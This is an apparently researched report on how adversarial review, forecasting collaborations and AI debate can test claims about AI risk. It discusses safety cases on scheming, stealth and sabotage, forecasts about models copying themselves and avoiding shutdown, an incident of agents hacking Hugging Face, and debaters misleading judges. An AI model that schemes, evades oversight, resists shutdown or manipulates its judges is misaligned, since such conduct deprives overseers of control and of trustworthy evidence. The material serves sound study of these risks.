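The team weighed the test results by asking how much more likely those results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. The likelihood ratio in DNA analysis makes the same comparison, but the reviewers declined to give numbers because the tests overlapped and any probabilities would have been very subjective. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth of top humans on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. They reached a similar conclusion about situational awareness.

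Finally, they wrote three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that the safety case doesn't justify using the system. It ties separate doubts together into a position that the developer can attack in turn:

- DeepMind's tests could not establish that the abilities were absent. They covered a narrow range of tasks, and DeepMind had not proved that the model was trying its best.
- Human oversight of a model is less reliable than oversight of an employee, because a model can work faster and produce more than people can realistically check.
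- Testing the product is not enough. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power also examine how the organisation works, and DeepMind's case left this out.

Some of the most basic findings were about scope. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything or had written it purely as research. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. They wanted to know when the case would expire, since it relied on the AI lacking certain abilities and DeepMind has commercial reasons to improve some of them.

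The reviewers held the safety case to the standard for a real deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it as research, the missing hazard analyses matter less, but the objections to its evidence still apply. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and being unusually open about possible defeaters, and they attributed the gaps to the state of the field. DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a reply, so outsiders don't know which criticisms it accepts.

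### What live questioning would add, and what writing does better

One early meeting with DeepMind might have saved the reviewers weeks. They could have asked whether the CrowdStrike failure would count as severe harm, which takes a minute to answer. If DeepMind had said yes, it would have had to revise its premise, and if it had said no, the reviewers would have needed a better counter-example. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early, on the first grounds they found, and asked for the missing documents. Instead they spent much of their effort reconstructing what DeepMind might have meant.

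METR had plenty of contact with Anthropic, but it both raised the objections and judged the answers. Kantrowitz wanted to keep those roles apart. A separate panel could have heard the disagreements that Anthropic thought it lacked time to resolve, and a biologist on the panel could have examined the step from AI research to other fields.

The panel could also have questioned the survey's respondents directly instead of reading summaries of what they told their employer. It would ask each of the five, separately and in confidence, what they had in mind when they first answered and what probability they would give now. It should also ask some of the eleven for their current probability. Then it could ask Anthropic and METR together what result would have changed their conclusion. If Anthropic couldn't name a plausible one, the survey was not much of a test.

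Written exchanges work better than spoken ones when the answer is in a company's records rather than anyone's memory, as it was with the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning. They also give no advantage to the more confident speaker, and they let people form a view before hearing anyone else's. They leave a precise record as well. METR reviewed dated versions of each report in 2026, so anyone can see which criticisms led to changes.

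A company can leave part of a written question unanswered. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about security incidents during its tests, the office of Representative Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, listed questions that it said the company had not fully answered. For example, the office had asked which models and what period Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether the three incidents it found were the only ones. Witnesses at the New York hearing also avoided questions, but there the next questioner usually moved on. It is probably best to send written questions first, give the company time to check its records, and then hold a short live session on whatever remains unanswered or disputed.

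### Who decides what reviewers may see and publish

The four reviews took place on quite different terms:

| Review | Time | Material beyond the public text | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, sabotage (October 2025) | 10 weeks | Unredacted drafts, internal review, written answers, one interview | Could check for confidential information |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sabotage (March 2026) | 3 weeks | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers | Could redact or veto |
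| Claude Opus 4.6, automated research (May 2026) | 7 weeks | Internal review, survey questions, summaries of the follow-ups | Could redact or veto |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, scheming (April 2026) | 3 months, part-time | A clarification of the main claim | Could comment on a draft |

When Anthropic blacked out parts of its sabotage reports, METR read the hidden text and told the public whether it mattered. METR considered what kind of information was missing, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were true, whether the company had fairly weighed them against the public's interest in knowing, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements. In March, METR thought all five redactions were justified on balance, but that the label on one of them, "public safety reasons", should also mention operational security. It also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one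 passage with little downside.

This arrangement resembles the protective order in Pickett, where an expert could read secret code without giving it to competitors. It works only for information that the developer put in the report and then redacted. In May, much of the important private evidence, such as the survey questions, had never been in the report, so no redaction showed that it was missing. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included that evidence.

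Even when a developer shares information, reviewers may be unable to check its accuracy. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, adjusted for better methods. METR used the estimate to judge how much more capable the new model might be, but could not verify it.

Anthropic could have vetoed the March and May reviews, but METR was free to tell people it was working on them, so a veto would have been hard to hide. In March, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. In May, Anthropic requested no redactions. METR says it wants to limit future publication checks to confidential information.

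The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lets outside reviewers publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they protect confidential information. Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law requires, and they may not have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days, which is tight, since METR needed 52 days in the spring for a single section.

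The policy's main weakness is that it requires an outside review only if the public report leaves out important information and Anthropic also concludes that a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. METR had found the company's evidence on almost exactly that question inadequate. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that its models are below the threshold, the policy doesn't require it to let an outsider check. The one safeguard is that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

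In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the Trust had not asked for an outside review. The risk report does contain a review by Claude, which raises at least one serious concern, that Anthropic's training may have undermined the company's own tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz shares this concern in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). But Claude is Anthropic's own model, so it is hardly an outside reviewer, especially for a report on whether such models can be trusted.

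The August report also covers an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable than its best public model at the time and does not plan to release. METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 partly because the public had used it for months without a disaster. Model 2 will have no such record, so a reviewer would have to rely on the company's logs and on tests run inside the company.

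Developers have allowed something like this before. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and made its own argument about that risk instead of commenting on the companies' arguments. It tested internal models and could read their reasoning. The companies approved which private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* (2026). The assessment ended in mid-March, four months before the cut-off date for the August report.

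## Forecasters and AI experts argue over the risk from AI

METR disputed Anthropic's evidence but agreed that the risk was very low. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the size of the risk from AI, with estimates typically hundreds of times apart. The project was an adversarial collaboration, which Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* as a method in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. Moderators guided the discussion, but no panel ruled on who was right. The institute wanted to know why the two sides disagreed and what would change their minds.

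### Who took part and what they did

The institute had already tried a larger version, a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Critics suspected that many participants had never properly engaged with the arguments, so the institute designed a smaller, more intensive project. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

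The 11 sceptics came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction below 1% and explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. To find them, it started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

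Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when exchanges turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the main issue. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

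The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. One of these three made the largest change, from 60% to 30%. Another concerned participant went from 65% to 55% because the discussion led them to give more weight to futures in which AI takes control but people survive. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered theirs.

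### How the study measured a crux

Knowing that an event would change someone's mind is of little use if that person thinks the event is almost impossible. The researchers therefore considered both how far an outcome would shift a person's view and how likely the person thought it was. Participants estimated the chance that an event would happen, usually by 2030, and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe that each person's estimates implied if the event did not happen.

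Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. They think a crux has a 20% chance of resolving yes, in which case they would go up to 25%. Their estimate after a no, *x*, has to satisfy:

$$10\% = 0.2 \times 25\% + 0.8 \times x, \qquad x = 6.25\%$$

The possible rise and fall in a person's estimate of the risk have to balance, because someone who expects to be more worried on average after learning the answer should already be more worried. Here the estimate has a 20% chance of rising by 15 points and an 80% chance of falling by 3.75 points. These cancel out, since 20% of 15 and 80% of 3.75 are both 3.

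The value of information measures how much the answer is expected to move one person. If *C* is the crux and *U* the catastrophe, it is:

$$VOI = P(C)\,D\big(P(U \mid C),\,P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } C)\,D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } C),\,P(U)\big)$$

$$D(q,p) = q \log_{10}\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log_{10}\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

*D* is the improvement in a forecaster's expected score from replacing an old estimate *p* with a better one, *q*. It uses logarithms because the researchers thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. In the example, the crux's value of information is about 0.011. This is about 8% of the maximum, 0.141, which is the value of information from an oracle who reveals whether the catastrophe will happen.

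The value of discrimination measures how much resolving a crux is expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. It is their current disagreement minus their expected disagreement after the crux resolves. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael. The crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory.

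| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The study put the chance of a yes at about 22%, a compromise between the two sides' estimates. Weighting the outcomes by that chance gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than today. On the study's logarithmic scale, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%.

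All of this narrowing comes from the compromise. If Yael's own 31.5% is used, Yael's average estimate after the answer is still 22.9%, as it must be, and Blake's estimate hardly changes with either answer. The gap shrinks only because Blake thinks a no is more likely than Yael does, and a no would lower Yael's estimate. A question can therefore score well because the two sides predict different answers, even if one of them would barely react to the result.

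### The questions that scored highest and lowest

The groups and the institute came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. The table shows each group's median value of information, as a share of what an oracle would provide. It also shows the expected change in disagreement for the median pair of opponents.

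| Question, resolving by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will METR or a similar evaluator find that models can copy themselves, gain resources and avoid shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% smaller |
| Will the median superforecaster put AI extinction risk at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% smaller |
| Will three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | 2.43% | 0% | 10.33% larger |
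| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0% | 2.11% smaller |
| Will superforecasters be at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | 0% | 0.45% | No change |
| Will the US economy grow by an average of at least 4% a year? | 0% | 0% | 0.09% smaller |

Each group learned most from whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The researchers think participants saw such a change as a sign of new evidence, which is reasonable but doesn't identify what that evidence would be. The question about alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would probably widen the disagreement between the groups. Both expected the answer to be no, which would make concerned participants more worried and leave most sceptics' views unchanged.

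For the concerned group, the question of whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was more informative than any question about 2030. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it made no difference.

### Why the researchers thought they disagreed

The researchers tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the groups had not engaged with or understood each other. They rejected it because each side summarised the other's arguments well in a closing survey. Their report describes the evidence against this explanation as moderate in one place and strong in another, and "moderate" seems right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's arguments left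 out the first one on that group's list, that survival requires many things to go right.

This omission matters because the sceptics' main argument has the same form. They thought many separate things would have to go wrong before humanity died out, and multiplied the probabilities to get a low probability of extinction. The concerned group arrived at a low probability of survival because they thought it required many things to go right. Each side treats the outcome it expects as the default and asks the other to prove every step. The verdict on aspartame similarly depended on who bore the burden of proof. A sceptic who could list the other side's claims about technology may still have missed this part of its reasoning.

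The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. This accounted for little of the gap, since even the best crux would close only about 5% of it. The study didn't measure how people would react to several surprises together, so a combination of events might close more of the gap.

The researchers found more support for the third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the long term. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median sceptic put the chance at 90%, the median concerned participant at 88%). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 40%,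 and the sceptics put it at 30%. The longer period only partly explains why these numbers are so close, because "very bad" also covered a halving of the population and widespread misery. For these outcomes, the gap by 2100 was already much smaller, at 35% against 7.6%.

The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly, while the concerned group thought that past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI. Another commenter objected that this is a general worldview only if the concerned group reasons the same way about other subjects. If the group reasons this way only about AI, the commenter argued, it may be protecting a favourite idea. The study covered only AI, so its results don't show how the group reasons about other subjects.

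### How the forecasts have fared

The 2022 tournament's superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, according to the Longterm Wiki. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a September 2025 follow-up that found both groups had badly underestimated progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that had since occurred. These figures cover the whole tournament, not just the 11 sceptics who later joined the 2023 project.

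On one of the 2023 questions, the sceptics expected more of AI than the concerned group did. The question was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the famous unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. Neither group thought the answer would be strong evidence about the danger. The median sceptic's risk estimate was 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no, and the concerned group's median estimate was lower after a yes than after a no.

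The capability forecasts therefore don't show who is right about catastrophe. Faster progress is evidence against the sceptics' expectation that technology takes a long time to develop and spread. It is weaker evidence about whether an advanced AI would have a reason to kill everyone, or whether doing so would be as hard as the sceptics believed.

Other questions may need a judge to decide whether the predicted event happened. One was whether a developer would try to disable one of its own expensive systems after the system had, for example, hacked something without being told to. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance and the median concerned participant 30%. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI then stopped the agents, a concerned participant could say that this counted, while a sceptic could reply that ending a test run isn't the same as disabling a model.

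### Did eight weeks of argument fail?

The discussion failed to persuade, partly because of who took part. The sceptics had given low estimates in a tournament that already included months of debate, so the institute had selected people who had heard some of the arguments and stayed unconvinced. Their estimates also started so low that they could not consistently expect to move far. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later rising to 1%, because that belief would already justify an estimate above 0.1%. The result is weak evidence about people who are undecided or have no side to defend, such as the judges whose beliefs *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) tracked.

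The participants also had little new evidence to react to. In a typical scientific adversarial collaboration, opponents run an experiment together and see the result. The 2023 forecasters got only as far as designing tests, most of which will have results by 2030. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 scientific adversarial collaborations. About a third said their beliefs had changed and about a quarter said they had not, but the usual benefit was a clearer understanding of the problem. All 29 came from finished or nearly finished projects, so the survey left out collaborations that collapsed.

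Karger also argues that locating a disagreement is useful even when nobody changes their mind. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says that people in policy debates rarely state the belief they start from, which makes it hard to discuss where they differ. The 2023 project made its participants' starting beliefs clear and showed that some popular topics, such as economic growth by 2030, were hardly relevant to their dispute. But the project can't be said to have found the cause of the disagreement, because the best short-term crux left about 95% of the gap unexplained.

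One commenter on the announcement drew a harsher conclusion, writing that an argument is probably bad if it is long and still can't move intelligent people with good forecasting records. The commenter added that people who work on AI safety have more reason to resist changing their minds, because their work matters far more if the danger is real, whereas superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimate to 2% or 3%. This is a fair point about motives, but superforecasters are also known for a method that relies on past rates, which the concerned group was asking them to set aside. Their record is also weaker evidence here than the commenter suggests, because it comes mostly from political questions that resolved within two years, and they did badly on AI progress.

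The project's payments could not reward accuracy, because nobody can wait until 2100 to be paid. Open Philanthropy funded the work, helped choose one side, and would have supplied the panel that decided whether AI had caused a catastrophe. Each group had 11 people, so the ranking of many cruxes could easily be due to chance. Some answers were also unstable. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said that two increasingly deadly or costly AI disasters by 2030 would raise their risk estimate to 37%. When the group spent about an hour on the same question, the median was 17%, which was lower than most of their initial risk estimates.

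A single percentage also doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star could be from one in six to four in six, and a single number would leave out that range. A forecaster who says 0.1% may have good evidence that catastrophe is very unlikely, or may know of no reason to expect one.

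### What a panel could borrow

Disputes between evaluators suit this method better than the fate of humanity does, because a panel can often order a test and have the result within weeks. Take the two evaluators who disagreed about whether failed break-in attempts would alert a company's defenders. Suppose the panel asks how likely the model is to get into a typical small company's network unnoticed within ten attempts. The developer's evaluator says 10% and the outside evaluator 60%. The panel proposes a test on networks with ordinary alarms, and before running it asks each evaluator to predict the result and say what they would conclude:

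| | Developer's evaluator | Outside evaluator | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that alarms catch most failed attempts | 80% | 30% | |
| Estimate now | 10% | 60% | 50 |
| Estimate if alarms catch most | 5% | 25% | 20 |
| Estimate if they don't | 30% | 75% | 45 |

This is a much better crux than any in the 2023 study. Either result would narrow the gap, and if the panel combines the two predictions as the study did, it should expect a gap of about 31 points after the test. If both evaluators had said that no result would change their estimates, the panel would have learned before running the test that the evaluators disagreed about something else.

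The panel should publish these answers before the test, so that an evaluator who loses can't decide afterwards that the test never mattered. It should also agree on the wording and name someone to judge unclear results, to avoid an argument like the one about disabled systems. Estimates need more than ten minutes' thought, and the panel could ask for them again a day later to see whether they change.

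Finally, each evaluator could summarize the other's case, and the other could correct the summary until satisfied with it. The 2023 project asked for summaries but didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood their case. If it had, the concerned group could have pointed out that its first argument was missing.

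## Debates before judges who know less than the debaters

Researchers can measure accuracy when they have AI systems argue before a judge, because they choose questions whose answers they already know. The 2023 forecasting project and the studies of joint questioning in court did not measure it. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single advocate, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant does no better than a coin toss. Consultancy resembles a developer presenting its safety case with nobody assigned to oppose it.

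### How a judge can check an answer without finding it

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to point out the other's errors.

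Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices, and the judge has time to read only one. Debater A says $5.31 million and debater B says $5.30 million. A has to split the invoices in half and give a total for each half. The two totals must add up to A's answer, so if that answer is wrong, at least one of the totals is wrong too. B picks the half it disputes, A splits that half in two, and they continue. After ten splits they are arguing about a single invoice, which the judge reads. If A is lying, B can follow the error down to that invoice, but if A is honest, all of A's totals are correct and it doesn't matter which halves B picks.

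Irving and colleagues describe the advantage in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much computing they need. A judge who can do only quick calculations can check an answer that comes with a short proof, and problems with such proofs form a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and that most computer scientists believe is much larger. In a board game, for example, a single adviser trying to prove that White can force a win would have to cover every possible reply by Black. Two players can instead play one game as well as possible, and the judge only has to look at the final position. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) makes this comparison but concedes that few problems come in the form of a game.

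In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise images from only a few pixels of each one. When two debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

The proposal depends on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. This holds for the invoices because B can add up each half and see which total is wrong. It may fail for a long argument. Suppose a developer's case for a model's safety has 100 steps, each of which looks 99% certain. If the doubts are independent, the chance that every step is sound is only about 37%. A critic can have good reason to think the case is flawed without knowing where, and a judge who checks one step will almost certainly find nothing wrong. A dishonest critic could make the same vague complaint about a sound argument, so the judge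 can't simply side with the critic. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, suggest having one debater break the argument into smaller claims and the critic estimate how likely each is to be true, so that the critic no longer has to find the exact flaw. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, built the first full version of this procedure with AI agents. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

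### The hidden stories of 2022 to 2024

Early experiments with language models usually gave debaters more knowledge than the judge by hiding a text from the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a design in which the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge had to answer a question about it without having read it. Debaters could support their claims with certified quotations from the story. Very short debates didn't help human judges, but longer ones did better than consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that people judged these debates more accurately than AI models did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then reported the first clear gain from training models to debate, which an earlier attempt had failed to show.

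Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the story, so part of it came from debaters finding the relevant passage. Finding passages is still useful to a panel evaluating an AI system, which can't see the developer's logs unless somebody produces them. But it is different from helping a judge who has all the evidence and can't follow it.

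### Contested claims about COVID-19

The judges in those experiments had no reason to care how a story ended. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues wanted judges who already had opinions for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge the truth of claims such as "homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones". The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could cite scientific sources. Each session had three rounds, and the judge could ask questions.

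Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Rahman and colleagues say that final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, and the second difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups gained about 7 points from debate, but consultancy left mainstream judges 7.5 points less accurate and sceptics 5 points more accurate.

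The consultant was persuasive whether or not it was right, though more so when it was right. When it argued for the correct answer, 75% of judges who had started with the wrong one ended up correct, and when it argued against the correct answer, 51% of judges who had started with that answer abandoned it after a few minutes.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did, but still not very informative. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Always answering "50%" scores 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debate (0.231) and worse after consultancy (0.335).

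### Judges who start out wrong

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgments on scientific and technical topics that most people know little about. They first asked each person a general question, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The person then chose between two statements on a narrower point. In this example, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded exploratory research and gave up because the idea wasn't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, each defending one statement in three turns of at most 100 words, and the person chose again.

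| Who decided | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 92 people, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| – 47 with a true general belief | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| – 45 with a false general belief | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| 80 people, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The judges did worse than a coin toss before they had heard anything because many of them held the false general belief. The researchers wanted about half to hold it, and where the sample was lopsided they removed people at random from the larger group. Someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft don't exist will usually choose the wrong statement about American policy, so these judges lowered the starting figure. They also had the most room to improve, so the size of the gain depends on their share of the sample. If 80% of the judges had held the true belief, the same results would have given a rise from about 53% to 65%, or 12 points instead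 of 16.

The final figure, 57.6%, is also statistically compatible with guessing, since the margin of error with 92 people is about 10 points in either direction. But the pattern of changes suggests that the debate did more than confuse people. Of the 54 people who started out wrong, 19 (35%) switched to the correct answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right (11%) switched away from it. Confusion that left everyone guessing would also have raised accuracy, from 41% to 50%, but it would have moved both groups at about the same rate.

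The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker here than in the COVID-19 study. The two groups finished 9 points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce in samples of this size, and the consultancy group had started 10 points higher. The clearest difference was in people's confidence, which rose by 16 points after consultancy, even though accuracy fell slightly, and by 10 points after debate.

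Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one point helped people judge another point on the same topic. These judges were right 58.4% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but it was not significantly better than chance.

These scores are much lower than the best result from the hidden-story experiments, in which human judges reached 88%, as Rahman and colleagues note. The judges in the Carro study could not check the debaters' claims. In one debate, one debater said that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976, the other said that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist, and the rules forbade looking it up. The judge had only one debater's word against the other's, whereas in the invoice example the argument ends with an invoice that the judge can read. Some of the answers were also debatable. The researchers wrote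 the statements themselves, without expert verification, and counted it as true that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, which depends on what counts as an organ.

Before any debate, most of the commercial models used as judges chose correctly at least 84% of the time, far more often than people did after debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's score from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these models probably knew most of the facts from training. So the result is weak evidence about how debate would affect an AI judge facing a question it can't answer.

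They also instructed AI judges to hold a true or false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4, when told to hold a false belief, was right 13% of the time before debate and 8% after. The model may have been obeying the instruction rather than being extremely stubborn. By contrast, when Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the profiles of their human participants, accuracy after debate was 78.5%, compared with 69.8% for the same model without a profile.

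### Votes, discussion and who sits on the panel

A panel can be more accurate than its members. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability:

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

A majority vote of three independent judges is right 64.8% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Voting amplifies the judges' shared tendency, so it helps only if most of them tend to be right.

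Carro and colleagues simulated panels of judges by combining answers that people had given individually. They sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes. They also tried weighting each vote in proportion to the voter's confidence.

| Panels of three | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
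| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| – most members had a true general belief | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| – most members had a false general belief | 19.4% | 44.4% |

The weighted vote gave the best human result in the study, and unlike the single judges' score, it is probably better than chance. But weighting raised the number of correct panels by only two, from 45 to 47. The voters also didn't know that their confidence would count. Members of a real panel would know, and anyone who wanted more influence could claim to be certain.

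The panel's membership mattered more than how it voted. After the same kind of debate, panels on which most members started with a true belief were right 86% of the time, while other panels were wrong more than half the time. A party that could choose the panel would gain more from doing so than from improving its argument.

In another part of the study, people who had read a debate met in an online chat for 3 to 10 minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the chat and 62.2% after it. They were more confident at the end than before the debate, so an observer who saw only the finished discussion might have thought it had helped.

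AI judges gave in to the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% for the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, the minority gave in 54% of the time, and overall accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Most of the drop came from panels where the majority was right at the start, where accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. Minority judges who were right gave up the correct answer more often than mistaken ones adopted it, even though the correct judges were more confident on average.

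Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of seven judges built from different models and given different personal backgrounds, but made no significant difference on panels of identical models. The researchers changed the models and the backgrounds at the same time, so it is unclear which of them helped. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three when the extra members added no variety.

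There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Carro and colleagues cite work by Voudouris and co-authors (2026), who argue that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic error. If all the jurors make the same error, one trick works on all of them. A jury whose members make different errors is harder to fool, unless the debater can find an argument that exploits several errors at once.

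### Can a debater manipulate the judge?

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested debate with detective stories. In each debate, one AI model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, before a judge who hadn't read the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four techniques: repeating an early impression to anchor the judge's view, arguing fallaciously, using professional jargon, or speaking longer. The manipulated side was right in some debates and wrong in others.

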